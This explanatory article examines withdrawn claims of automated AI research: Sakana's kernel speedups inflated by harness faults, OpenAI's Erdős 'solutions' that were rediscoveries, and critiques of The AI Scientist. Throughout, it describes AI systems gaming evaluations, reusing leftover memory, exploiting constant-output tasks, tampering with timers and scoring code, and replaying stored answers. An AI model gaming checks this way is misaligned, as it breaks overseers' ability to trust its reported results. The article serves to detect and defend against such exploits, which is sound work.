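# Retracted claims of automated AI research: reward hacking, rediscovery and how to check for them

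## The withdrawn claims and the terms needed to judge them

An automated research system is AI software that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced one called The AI Scientist in 2024. In 2025, Sakana claimed that AI had produced computer code that ran many times faster than existing code, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claimed that its model had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Within days, outsiders tested the code and could not confirm its speed, and a mathematician pointed out that OpenAI's model had only found solutions already in the literature. The companies then deleted or scaled back their claims. Independent researchers also tested The AI Scientist and found many faults.

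| Date | What the makers announced | What others found | What the makers then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer writes code for graphics processors that runs 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations | Some of the code owed its score to a fault in Sakana's own tests | Apologised within days, repaired the tests and gave a much lower estimate |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 has solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems | The solutions were already in print | Deleted most of the posts and later described the work as literature search |
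| 2024, with an independent review in February 2025 | Sakana's AI Scientist automates the whole research cycle | It labelled known ideas as novel, and five of twelve experiments failed | Kept the claim and published a fuller account in 2026 that lists the system's limitations |

The code in the first case consists of kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI models run on. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. PyTorch is a widely used software library with its own kernels, which Sakana set out to beat. Halfacree (2025) reported the claim in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* and added the apology in an update of 24 February.

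The problems in the second case come from the many conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Bloom answered OpenAI's posts by explaining that "open" on his site meant only that he had not seen a solution. The review in the third case is *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), who installed the system and ran it on a topic they knew well.

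### The basic terms

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designer wanted it to capture. For example, an AI agent asked to fix a bug might disable the checks in the test file, so that the test passes but the bug remains. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found models doing this in the logs of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They call it "grader gaming", one of several names for much the same thing.

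These tests are part of an *evaluation harness*, the code that runs a submitted solution, checks its correctness and measures its score. Sakana's harness loaded each new kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's within a set tolerance, and timed it.

A *baseline* is the existing program or result against which someone measures an improvement. For kernels the usual measure is the *speedup*, the baseline's running time divided by the new program's:

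speedup = baseline time ÷ new time

A speedup of 2x means a kernel runs in half the baseline's time, and anything under 1x is a slowdown. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the kernel. In Sakana's technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that their kernels were at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, but at least as fast as PyTorch's own compiled version on only 149.

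*Rediscovery* means presenting an already published result as new, whether the system looked it up, remembered it from training or worked it out again. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan give an example in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 proved a bound for them on a problem about error-correcting codes, and they soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier.

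*Contamination* is the presence of a problem's solution in a model's training data or in sources it can search. CAISI found in its logs that models had searched the internet for published walkthroughs of a set of hacking exercises. Contamination and rediscovery can each occur without the other, because contamination is a condition of the test and rediscovery is a fault in the claim. A model may solve a problem honestly even when its training data contains the answer, but an outsider will have trouble telling. Comparing scores on material from before and after the training data ends gives a rough estimate of the effect. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a program that predicts which papers a conference will accept. The program's balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 69% for years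 that the training data might cover and 66% for the year after, which suggests that contamination helped a little.

### Why reward hacking needs no intent

Sakana said that its system had found a way to "cheat", but the mechanism doesn't require a decision to deceive. For each operation, the AI CUDA Engineer asked a group of language models for four new kernels at a time. The harness tested and timed them. The software then showed the models up to five of the kernels that had passed, sorted from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round.

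Suppose the harness has a fault that lets a kernel pass without doing its work. Such a kernel takes almost no time, so it outscores every kernel that does the work, and the models treat it as the best example to imitate. The loop selects for measured speedup, which is the true speedup plus an error, and nothing in the loop separates the two. Once real improvements become hard to find, a high score is easier to reach through a large error.

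Even a rare fault of this kind can determine the headline result, so the most impressive number in a set deserves the most suspicion. Sakana's archive holds 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 passed the correctness test. If one in a thousand of those had passed because of a fault, about seventeen kernels would be affected. They would hardly change the median speedup, but they would probably include the largest speedups in the archive, which are the ones a company announces.

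Training can produce the same effect as search. The American standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, notes that developers who use reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well) must design tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model may then use such strategies in later evaluations. Some models may also break a rule they have understood, which NIST treats as a separate and important issue. In NIST's view, whether a measurement is valid depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. This seems right for research claims too, because a false claim of a 100x speedup is false regardless of what happened inside the model.

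Faulty scoring rules also occur outside Sakana's work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models given only the task description could game 323 of them, or 16%.

### Four outcomes that people call "retraction"

In scholarly publishing, a retraction is a formal notice that a published journal article is unreliable. None of the three cases involved one. OpenAI's claims were posts on X, and Sakana published its kernel results in a company report. When The Decoder wrote that critics had led OpenAI's researchers to "retract or amend" their claims, it used "retract" in the everyday sense. That sense covers at least four outcomes, and each supports a different conclusion.

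The Erdős announcement is a claim withdrawn as false. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the ten problems were previously unsolved, but they had already been solved, and his post is no longer up. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke make the smaller, true claim that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site had not marked as solved. The announcement counts as withdrawn because no part of the claim that made news, that GPT-5 had solved open problems, held up, though one could argue that OpenAI corrected it to the smaller claim. Some of the criticism was also overstated, such as the statement by Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". At least one of the papers it found mentions neither Erdős nor his question,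 so matching the two took some mathematical reading.

Sakana still maintained that its system can speed up GPU code, but it reduced the gain it claimed. *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha's preliminary estimate that the improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". Read as a gain in speed, that is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x, compared with 10x to 100x in the original announcement. The median in Sakana's amended report, 1.34x across all 250 tasks, falls inside the lower range. However, the correction did not reach the web page where Lange and colleagues present their kernel archive, which lists speedups of up to 381x and 147x for two operations. Sakana also introduced a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, on the grounds that existing ones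 have loopholes.

Critics have attacked the claim that the AI Scientist automates research from end to end, but its makers have not withdrawn it. Beel and colleagues found that the system had labelled all twelve of its research ideas as novel, including some well-known ones, and they judged its manuscripts to be on the level of an unmotivated undergraduate's. They also called it "a significant leap forward in research automation", because it produces a complete manuscript for a few dollars. Its makers, Lu and colleagues, repeated the claim in their account of the system, published in *Nature* in March 2026. They concede that it often has naive ideas, implements them incorrectly or cites sources inaccurately. Both papers can be right, since the system can cover every stage of research and still do several of them badly.

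The same project also produced a paper for which the word "withdrawn" can be most misleading, because the withdrawal was planned. Sakana submitted three papers written by its system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average reviewer score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the team had agreed this with the organisers beforehand, since researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human ones. No error prompted the withdrawal, so it is no evidence against the paper. But the paper is limited evidence of the system's ability, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the other two papers fell short.

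### Why safety researchers follow these claims

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards once their models reach a stated level of ability at AI research and development, called an *AI R&D capability threshold*. They set such thresholds because AI that improves AI could speed up the arrival of its own successors. Sakana stated this as an ambition in a press release quoted in ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*, which says the path to much stronger systems "is to automate the development of AI using AI". The newsletter Import AI (2025) argued that better kernels make it cheaper and quicker to train the next model, which may then write even better kernels. A false claim of automated research can persuade a developer or a government that a threshold is near when it isn't, and it makes the next warning harder to believe.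 If everyone dismisses a true claim, a capable system runs under safeguards meant for a weaker one. This second error is already a practical danger, since *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) notes that AI systems have recently resolved several open problems in mathematics. Anyone who concluded from October 2025 that such announcements are always hype has since been wrong. The tests that might settle whether a claim is true also have the weakness already described. NIST cites the evaluation group METR, which saw models tamper with scoring code during evaluations of AI R&D ability.

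### The order of checks

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that evaluators report correctness, novelty, autonomy, reproducibility and other qualities separately. This advice applies to single announcements as well as whole systems. It makes sense to check correctness before novelty, because if a claimed speedup isn't real, there is no need to search the literature for its origins.

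1. Is the measurement sound? For code, this means reading the harness and asking how a program could score well without doing the work. For mathematics, it means checking that the proof is correct. Sakana's kernels failed at this point. The solutions to the Erdős problems were never in doubt here, since mathematicians had published them long before.

2. Does the result survive a stricter test? A harness can be free of loopholes and still be lenient. New inputs or a stronger baseline may shrink a real gain to very little.

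3. Is the result new? The Erdős announcement failed on this question. A problem that is truly open rules out copying a complete solution, but the answer still comes in degrees. Adamczewski points out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, which makes it hard to say how much in them is novel.

4. Does the paper support the claim? A fluent manuscript can report experiments that went wrong, so the reviewer has to compare the text with the code and the logs. Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts they generated.

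5. How should runs that cheated count? This question arises when an evaluator scores an agent over many attempts and some of them exploited the test. Counting those attempts as successes, as failures or not at all gives three different scores. The gap may be trivial or not: in CAISI's logs, cheating accounted for successful solutions in at least 0.1% of attempts by one route on a coding benchmark, and in at least 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark.

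## Checking a measured speedup: Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The first check on a claimed speedup is whether the harness measured real work. For some of Sakana's fastest kernels, the harness did not.

Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, after testing it on KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University. In each task, a language model receives PyTorch code and has to write a faster kernel that computes the same result. Sakana used 250 tasks at three levels: 100 basic operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 whole neural networks.

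### The four stages

Lange and colleagues describe a pipeline in which each stage feeds the next.

1. *Convert.* PyTorch code usually bundles an operation with its stored weights. A language model rewrites it as a plain function that takes the weights as inputs, because models translated this form more reliably.

2. *Translate.* A model writes a CUDA kernel for the function. The harness compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If either step fails, another model call summarises the error and the first model tries again. This stage produced a passing kernel for about 91.6% of the tasks, or 229 of 250.

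3. *Optimise.* The passing kernel starts the evolutionary search described earlier. The search runs for ten rounds of four kernels, so each operation gets 40 attempts, written by a mix of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek models. The prompts include profiling data, which show where a kernel spends its time. Some prompts ask for a "crossover", a new kernel that combines ideas from several good ones.

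4. *Reuse.* The software keeps successful kernels in an archive. For a new task it looks up kernels for the most similar operations and shows them to the model as examples. This rescued 6 of 15 tasks that had failed at the translation stage.

Sakana put the cost at about $15 per kernel and the time at under two hours.

The search rewarded speed, on condition that the kernel passed the correctness test. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, wrote a rule of this kind as a formula when they trained their own model on KernelBench tasks:

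score = 0.3 × correct + (baseline time ÷ kernel time) × correct

Here "correct" is 1 if the kernel passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. A working kernel with a speedup of 1.3x scores 1.6. A kernel that does no work but passes anyway, with an apparent speedup of 147x, scores 147.3, about 90 times as much. Sakana's search didn't use this formula, but it had the same structure. A faulty kernel that reached the archive could also affect other tasks, since stage 4 would use it as an example for similar operations.

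### What the headline left out

In its announcement, as quoted by Import AI, Sakana promised speedups "as high as 10—100x". This describes the best kernels but is easy to mistake for a typical result. The revised version of Sakana's paper gives the whole distribution. In the table below, "first drafts" are the kernels from stage 2, taking the best from all the models Sakana tried, and "finished kernels" are those from the complete system. All speedups are relative to ordinary PyTorch.

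| Level | First drafts: upper quartile | First drafts: fastest | Finished kernels: median | Tasks at least as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic operations | 1.16x | 39.63x | 1.13x | 63 of 100 |
| 2: short sequences | 1.31x | 112.45x | 1.54x | 93 of 100 |
| 3: whole networks | 1.42x | 3.10x | 1.29x | 30 of 50 |
| All | | 112.45x | 1.34x | 186 of 250 |

Counting only the 186 successes raises the overall median speedup to 1.52x. On level 2, three quarters of the first drafts were at most 31% faster than PyTorch, while the fastest was 112 times faster. A gap this large can be real, but each kernel that causes it needs an explanation.

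In the announcement, Lange and colleagues also made the more modest claims that their kernels beat PyTorch on 81% of 229 tasks and that 20% of kernels were at least twice as fast. The 229 tasks are the ones that were translated successfully, and 81% of them is 186, the same number as in the revised table. That is 74% of all 250 tasks. The unchanged number suggests that the correction affected a few extreme results but not the typical ones, although Sakana may never have recounted.

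Three operations in the revised paper's lists of highlights exceed 50x, and each has a different story.

The 57x speedup for multiplication by a diagonal matrix may well be real. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. For two n × n matrices, this takes n² multiplications, compared with n³ for a general routine that also multiplies the zeros. The speedup would then be measured correctly, but against a wasteful baseline, so it is little evidence of how well the system writes kernels for operations that experts have already tuned.

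The 112x kernel belongs to a level 2 task that applies a 3D convolution, then group normalisation, then a mean. Group normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in each group so that, with PyTorch's default settings, they average zero. The final mean is then zero for every input, apart from rounding, so a kernel can skip the convolution, write zeros and pass. Zhong and colleagues class Sakana's kernel for this task as a constant-output exploit. The shortcut is valid algebra for the task as written, but the task stands in for part of a real network, where training changes the default settings and the mean is no longer zero.

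The third operation, with an 84x speedup, includes a mean followed by a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If the mean reduces the list to a single number, the softmax always outputs 1. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the makers' revision of the benchmark, lists tasks with this pattern among the level 2 tasks that needed repair. The 84x kernel probably benefited from the same defect.

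Sakana's results already contained warning signs about the last two. Both kernels came from DeepSeek-R1 and first appeared at the translation stage, where the prompts didn't ask for speed. No other model's first draft exceeded 11x on any level 2 task.

On their project page, Lange and colleagues claim even larger speedups, including the 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. This figure is hard to believe. Multiplying two such n × n matrices takes about n³/6 multiplications instead of n³, so skipping the zeros can save a factor of six at most. To reach 147x, the kernel would also have to perform each remaining multiplication about 24 times as efficiently as the existing code, at the same numerical precision. Yet Sakana's paper reports that matrix multiplication was hard to improve, because PyTorch often relies on highly tuned libraries for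 it.

A more general version of this argument works for any operation. A GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data, and together they set a floor on the running time:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ peak memory rate)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 chip. The arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.029, so any kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds has a fault. This minimum time also limits the speedup. If PyTorch's kernel runs at a tenth of the chip's limit, no replacement can be more than ten times faster. Tri Dao, who wrote the widely used FlashAttention kernels, reportedly put Sakana's result at about 30 times the theoretical maximum.

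Sakana's result can also be compared with METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which appeared on 14 February, six days before the announcement, and used a filtered version of the same benchmark. METR gave most of its models 300 attempts per problem, compared with Sakana's 40. Its best combined result was an average speedup of 2.01x, and its largest speedup on any problem was 30x. These results make a figure of 147x surprising enough to check by hand, though they don't prove it wrong, since the two systems worked differently.

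### How a kernel can pass without doing the work

The exploit that outsiders identified depends on how PyTorch manages memory. A *tensor* is an array of numbers, such as a matrix. When a program no longer needs a tensor, PyTorch keeps its block of memory and reuses it for a later request of the same size, because getting new memory from the GPU is slow. PyTorch doesn't erase the block first, and the command `torch.empty` creates a tensor without overwriting what is there, so an "empty" tensor may contain old numbers.

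A simplified harness for the triangular task needs three lines:

```
expected = tril(matmul(A, B))
output   = candidate(A, B)
passed   = close(expected, output)
```

Here `matmul` multiplies the matrices, `tril` sets everything above the diagonal to zero, and `close` compares two results within a tolerance. Suppose A has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and B has the rows (4, 0) and (5, 6). On the reading of porridgeraisin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, the exploit then goes like this:

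1. The harness runs the reference. `matmul` computes the product, with rows (4, 0) and (23, 18), and stores it in a block of memory, X.

2. `tril` writes its result into a second block, Y. The product of two lower triangular matrices is already lower triangular, so `tril` changes nothing, and both blocks now hold the correct answer.

3. The program has no further use for X. PyTorch marks the block as free, but the numbers stay in it.

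4. The candidate kernel asks for an output tensor of the same shape and receives X.

5. The candidate writes nothing, or only part of the answer, and returns X.

6. The harness compares X with Y, finds the same numbers in both, and passes the kernel.

The timer then records how long the candidate took to do almost nothing.

Requesting an uncleared tensor isn't suspicious by itself. An ordinary matrix-multiplication kernel in Sakana AI's archive allocates its output the same way, which is harmless because the kernel then overwrites every number. The faulty kernel may also look like an ordinary programming error. An error that stops a kernel from writing its results would normally make it fail the test at once, but in this harness the kernel passes with an excellent time.

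### How closely other accounts match

Baronio and colleagues found a similar fault in KernelBench's own harness. The harness ran the reference immediately before the candidate, and the candidate could receive the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that correctly computed only part of the answer still passed, because the old answer filled in the rest. They fixed this by running the candidate first. METR had removed a similar solution when inspecting its agents' work by hand. The solution was far too fast, and METR believed `torch.empty` had reused the memory of the correct reference solution.

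Sakana's exploit seems to be of the same kind, but the accounts differ on which block of memory the kernel received. *Kevin* describes it as the block holding the reference's final output, while porridgeraisin reads it as the one holding the intermediate product, which the reference had discarded. Porridgeraisin's version works only when the last step of a task leaves the answer unchanged, as `tril` does here. The version in *Kevin* could affect almost any task, provided the harness releases the reference's output before the candidate allocates memory.

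In its statement, Sakana mentions only a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that avoided the correctness check. Zhong and colleagues classify the triangular kernel as a case of reused memory. So there is good evidence that this kernel used leftover memory, but identifying the exact block depends on a commenter's explanation. Sakana took its tasks from KernelBench, but its harness may not have contained the lines that Baronio and colleagues corrected.

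Memory reuse doesn't explain why the constant-output kernel passes the convolution task. The task itself is flawed, so the kernel would pass even if the harness cleared all its memory.

### What readers found within a day

Sakana had published its kernels with the paper, which made the claim easy to test. Within about a day, several readers had tried to reproduce the speedups and failed. One user on X measured a kernel at roughly 0.33x the baseline's speed. In the revised paper, the first translated kernel for triangular multiplication runs at a similar 0.36x.

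Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, and that this should have made the team stop. This warning sign is useful because an outsider can spot it without reading code. The same kernel on the same chip should take about the same time whenever it runs. When two measurements differ by a large factor, at least one is probably a timing of something other than the computation.

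*AI CUDA Engineer*, a Scrapbox page of reactions in Japanese, includes two views of how serious the mistake was. Shane Gu, an AI researcher, complained that Sakana had made a grand announcement without even an intuitive test. Another user, kyo_takano, replied to the harsher critics that the fault could be detected only afterwards and that Sakana had certainly not intended it.

Nothing suggests that Sakana intended the error. The claim that nobody could have detected it beforehand is weaker, because METR had caught a similar case by looking at a result that was too fast. Sakana had also met a related problem. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. In Sakana's defence, fixing one exploit doesn't reveal the next. KernelBench's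 developers say that new exploits keep appearing after they patch old ones and are often harder to detect, so they recommend inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

### The correction

Sakana posted its apology on 22 February. According to the text on Scrapbox, the company thanked the user @main_horse for testing its kernels, acknowledged the memory exploit and said the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". It apologised for its "oversight", promised to revise the paper and said it had made the harness more robust.

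The apology had said that the exploit worked "in a number of cases". In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues softened this to "a small percentage of cases", without saying how many. Even a small percentage could affect the headline result, because it was drawn from the few fastest kernels.

David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, gave the preliminary estimate of a 10% to 100% gain mentioned earlier. Techmeme's summary of the Nikkei Asia report describes the original claim as a 100x speedup in training. That claim would have gone beyond the evidence even if every speedup had been real, because Sakana had not measured training. Its kernels covered only the forward pass, in which a network computes an output from an input. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, and Sakana's paper lists that as future work.

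Sakana corrected its publications unevenly. The revised paper describes the exploit and the repaired harness, but its abstract still claims gains of 50x or more for fused 3D convolutions, and the paper still highlights the 112x kernel. Later in 2025, Sakana wrote in the paper on its stricter benchmark that loopholes in KernelBench had allowed fake speedups of 50x to 120x. Both doubtful level 2 results fall within that range.

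In November 2025 the project page still listed its old figures, including 381x for instance normalisation. In a chart in the revised paper, the speedup for that operation appears to be only about 4x. For triangular multiplication, the paper's experiments with different search settings mostly gave between 0.4x and 2x, with one result of about 4.4x. By August 2026 the web address of the original announcement led to Sakana AI's report on the stricter benchmark, so a reader who follows an old link won't find the original claim or the apology there.

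Sakana also released the kernel archive as a dataset, under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it. The revised paper still calls the dataset "verified" and suggests training other models on it. If kernels that wrongly passed the tests are still labelled "correct" in the dataset, a model trained on them could learn to write more like them. Anyone who uses the dataset should first run the kernels through a repaired harness, since a correction by Sakana wouldn't reach copies people had already made.

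### Checks that would have caught it

The easiest fix is to run the candidate kernel before the reference, as Baronio and colleagues did, so that memory holds no correct answer for it to pick up. But this protects only the first trial. If the harness repeats the test with the same inputs, memory may hold the answer from the previous trial, so each trial needs new inputs.

The harness can deal with the problem more directly by filling the free blocks of memory, before the candidate runs, with a value that can't be right. NaN ("not a number") works well because it fails every ordinary comparison, so any part of the output that the kernel didn't write shows up as an error. Zero is a poor choice because it is the right answer for half of a triangular matrix and for the whole output of the convolution task.

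New inputs also expose a kernel that has stored an old answer, but they don't help when the right answer is the same for every input. In that case, the task itself has to change. METR looked for such tasks by running each one with different random seeds and checking whether the output varied enough. Together with its other filters, this removed 45 of the 250 tasks, and METR saved some others by varying the model's weights. In its revision, Stanford instead kept most of the flawed tasks but reordered or replaced the steps that cancelled each other out. It also added inputs from several probability distributions, since kernels that work on ordinary random numbers may fail on extreme ones.

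None of this protects the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from an AI agent (14.5% of the total) for exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was computing at lower numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels overwrote the functions that report elapsed time, and 100 moved their work to a part of the GPU's queue that the timer didn't measure. A further 67 computed the right answer during the correctness check, saved it and replayed it during the timed runs. These would pass even if the harness cleared memory and ran the candidate first, because they did compute the answer once. To catch them, the harness has to use new inputs in the timed runs and check those outputs too.

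Someone outside the project should time the kernel again, with a separate harness and preferably a clock that the submitted code can't reach, because the people who wrote the first harness are likely to repeat its assumptions when they re-test. Sakana's readers needed only the published code and a suitable GPU to run a better test.

A reader without a GPU can still check whether a claimed running time is shorter than the hardware allows, using only the size of the task and the chip's specification sheet. This check would have ruled out the most extreme claims, but it can't detect a false speedup of 1.5x, which is well within the hardware's limits.

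## Rerunning claimed speedups under stricter tests

A speedup measured with a sound harness can still mean little if the task was too easy or the baseline too slow. In September 2025, Sakana AI followed up its earlier work with robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting weights. It also reported that a newer version of its kernel-writing system averaged a 3.13x speedup on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels, but the average fell to 1.49x when Sakana removed the tasks it considered flawed.

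The new system wrote new kernels rather than rerunning the February ones, and it used later models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also used language models to check each batch of eight proposals for errors, and sent only the four that looked best to a GPU for testing. So the fall from 3.13x to 1.49x shows how much flawed tasks can inflate a score, but not how wrong the February results were.

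### Which tasks were flawed

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, presented their 250 tasks as a real-world engineering environment. Some of the tasks invite shortcuts, however. Sakana adapted the filters from METR's February 2025 study and removed a task if it met any of these five conditions:

1. All outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench accepts an answer within 0.01 of the reference, so a kernel could write zeros and pass.
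2. The outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01 across different weights and inputs, which lets a kernel return a stored answer.
3. The output is nearly uniform along an axis, so a kernel can compute one slice and copy it.
4. New inputs change the output by less than 0.01, so a kernel can ignore its input.
5. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged that the reference code was inefficient or did work that didn't affect the result.

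Sakana's appendix lists 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed. The four numerical conditions account for only 26. The other 62 are listed only because a language model flagged the baseline as wasteful, and some of those look like ordinary operations. One is RMSNorm, a normalisation step in Llama models, which Sakana also chose as a realistic task for robust-kbench. The 1.49x average may therefore leave out some real gains along with the false ones.

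The average speedup also depends on the type of mean used. If 3.13x is an arithmetic mean, the speedups on the 200 tasks add up to 626, and two kernels in Sakana's appendix, at 51x and 124x, account for 175 of that. Without those two, the average would be about 2.3x. METR used the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speedups, which is much less sensitive to extremes. If one kernel in 200 scores 124x and the others score 1x, the arithmetic mean is 1.62x and the geometric mean is 1.02x.

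Stricter tests can produce higher speedups. METR removed flawed tasks and suspicious solutions, yet it got an average speedup of 1.81x from three models whose best combined result in the original KernelBench experiments was 1.05x. It spent up to $35 per agent on a problem instead of about $1, and used better prompts and many more attempts. METR also counted a task as 1x whenever every attempt was slower than the reference, so its average could not fall below 1x. An evaluator who looks only for exaggerated results can miss that the original test gave the models too few resources.

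### Results on robust-kbench

Sakana then ran its system on twelve operations from its own benchmark, eight forward and four backward. The February system had not attempted backward operations. Sakana's summary reports forward gains of up to 2.5x and smaller backward gains, but the detailed results for Nvidia's H100 chip are more mixed. The last column of the table uses whichever version of PyTorch was faster.

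| Operation | Over ordinary PyTorch | Over compiled PyTorch | Over the faster of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: LayerNorm | 12.52x | 0.18x | 0.18x |
| Forward: Llama feedforward block | 1.00x | 1.02x | 1.00x |
| Forward: Llama RMSNorm | 3.93x | 2.39x | 2.39x |
| Forward: convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40x | 5.49x | 3.40x |
| Forward: cross-entropy | 0.91x | 24.87x | 0.91x |
| Forward: linear layer | 2.21x | 6.16x | 2.21x |
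| Forward: linear layer with ReLU | 2.65x | 5.58x | 2.65x |
| Forward: ResNet block | 2.49x | 2.59x | 2.49x |
| Backward: cross-entropy | 0.97x | 1.98x | 0.97x |
| Backward: linear layer | 1.19x | 1.84x | 1.19x |
| Backward: linear layer with ReLU | 1.20x | 1.87x | 1.20x |
| Backward: max pooling | 1.14x | 1.09x | 1.09x |

The LayerNorm kernel is 12.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but more than five times slower than the compiled version, which a user can get by adding one line of code. For forward cross-entropy, however, the compiled version was about 27 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, probably because the operation is so small that fixed overheads take up most of the time. A developer who reported only the comparison with the compiled version could advertise a 25x speedup for a kernel that is slower than ordinary PyTorch. Against whichever version of PyTorch is faster, five of the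 eight forward kernels still gain between 2.2x and 3.4x, which is a good result, but no backward kernel gains more than 20%.

Each kernel had to give correct answers at several input sizes, but the search had measured its speed at only one. When Sakana timed three of the kernels at sizes the search hadn't used, the kernels for LayerNorm and the linear layer with ReLU lost speed, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage. Engineers also tune kernels for particular sizes, so it would be unfair to call the first two results dishonest, but a claimed speedup should come with the sizes at which it holds.

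### A wasteful baseline: the diagonal matrix

The word "cheating", which Sakana uses for the two kernels in its appendix, fits neither of them very well. The 51x kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, the same task on which the February system had scored 57x. The task supplies the diagonal as a list of N numbers, which the PyTorch reference code expands into a full N × N matrix, almost all zeros, before running a general matrix multiplication. The kernel instead just multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching number in the list.

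The task's size and the chip's specifications are enough to estimate both times. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), a web page about a rival kernel-writing model, gives N as 4096 for both matrices. At four bytes per number, each matrix takes up 67 MB. The SXM version of the H100 has a peak memory rate of 3.35 TB per second, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, and a peak rate of about 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

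| | Full multiplication | Scaling the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion | 4096² ≈ 17 million |
| Minimum time for arithmetic | 2.05 ms | less than 0.001 ms |
| Data moved | three matrices, 201 MB | two matrices, 134 MB |
| Minimum time for data | 0.060 ms | 0.040 ms |
| Minimum time overall | 2.05 ms | 0.040 ms |

The ratio of the two minimum times is about 51, almost exactly the speedup Sakana measured. The match is partly luck, because real programs take somewhat longer than both minimums, but a speedup of this size is clearly possible.

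DeepReinforce's model found the same shortcut and wrote it as one line of ordinary PyTorch, which the company presents as a 64x success. A custom kernel would gain almost nothing over that line, since both have to move the same 134 MB. Even the full multiplication could run much faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that KernelBench times PyTorch without TF32, a slightly less precise number format that lets the chip use its tensor cores, units built for matrix arithmetic. TF32 takes a single setting to turn on and can make large multiplications up to eight times faster. Against a baseline with TF32 on, the 51x speedup would shrink to roughly 6x.

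The kernel doesn't cheat, since it gives the right answer for every input, and it would be useful to someone whose program contained this wasteful code. But the task is a flawed test of kernel writing, and the result is better described as the system noticing an inefficient formula. None of the numerical filters catches this, because the outputs are normal in size and depend on the inputs. The task is on Sakana's list only because of Sonnet's judgement.

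### A task with a constant answer: softmax over one number

The task behind the 124x kernel runs a 3D transposed convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a bias, applies softmax and then tanh, and multiplies by a fixed factor. It has the same defect that probably explains February's 84x kernel. The averaging leaves softmax only one number, z, so its output is always exp(z) ÷ exp(z) = 1. Every number in the final output is therefore tanh(1), about 0.76, times the fixed factor, and the convolution, by far the most expensive step, has no effect on the answer.

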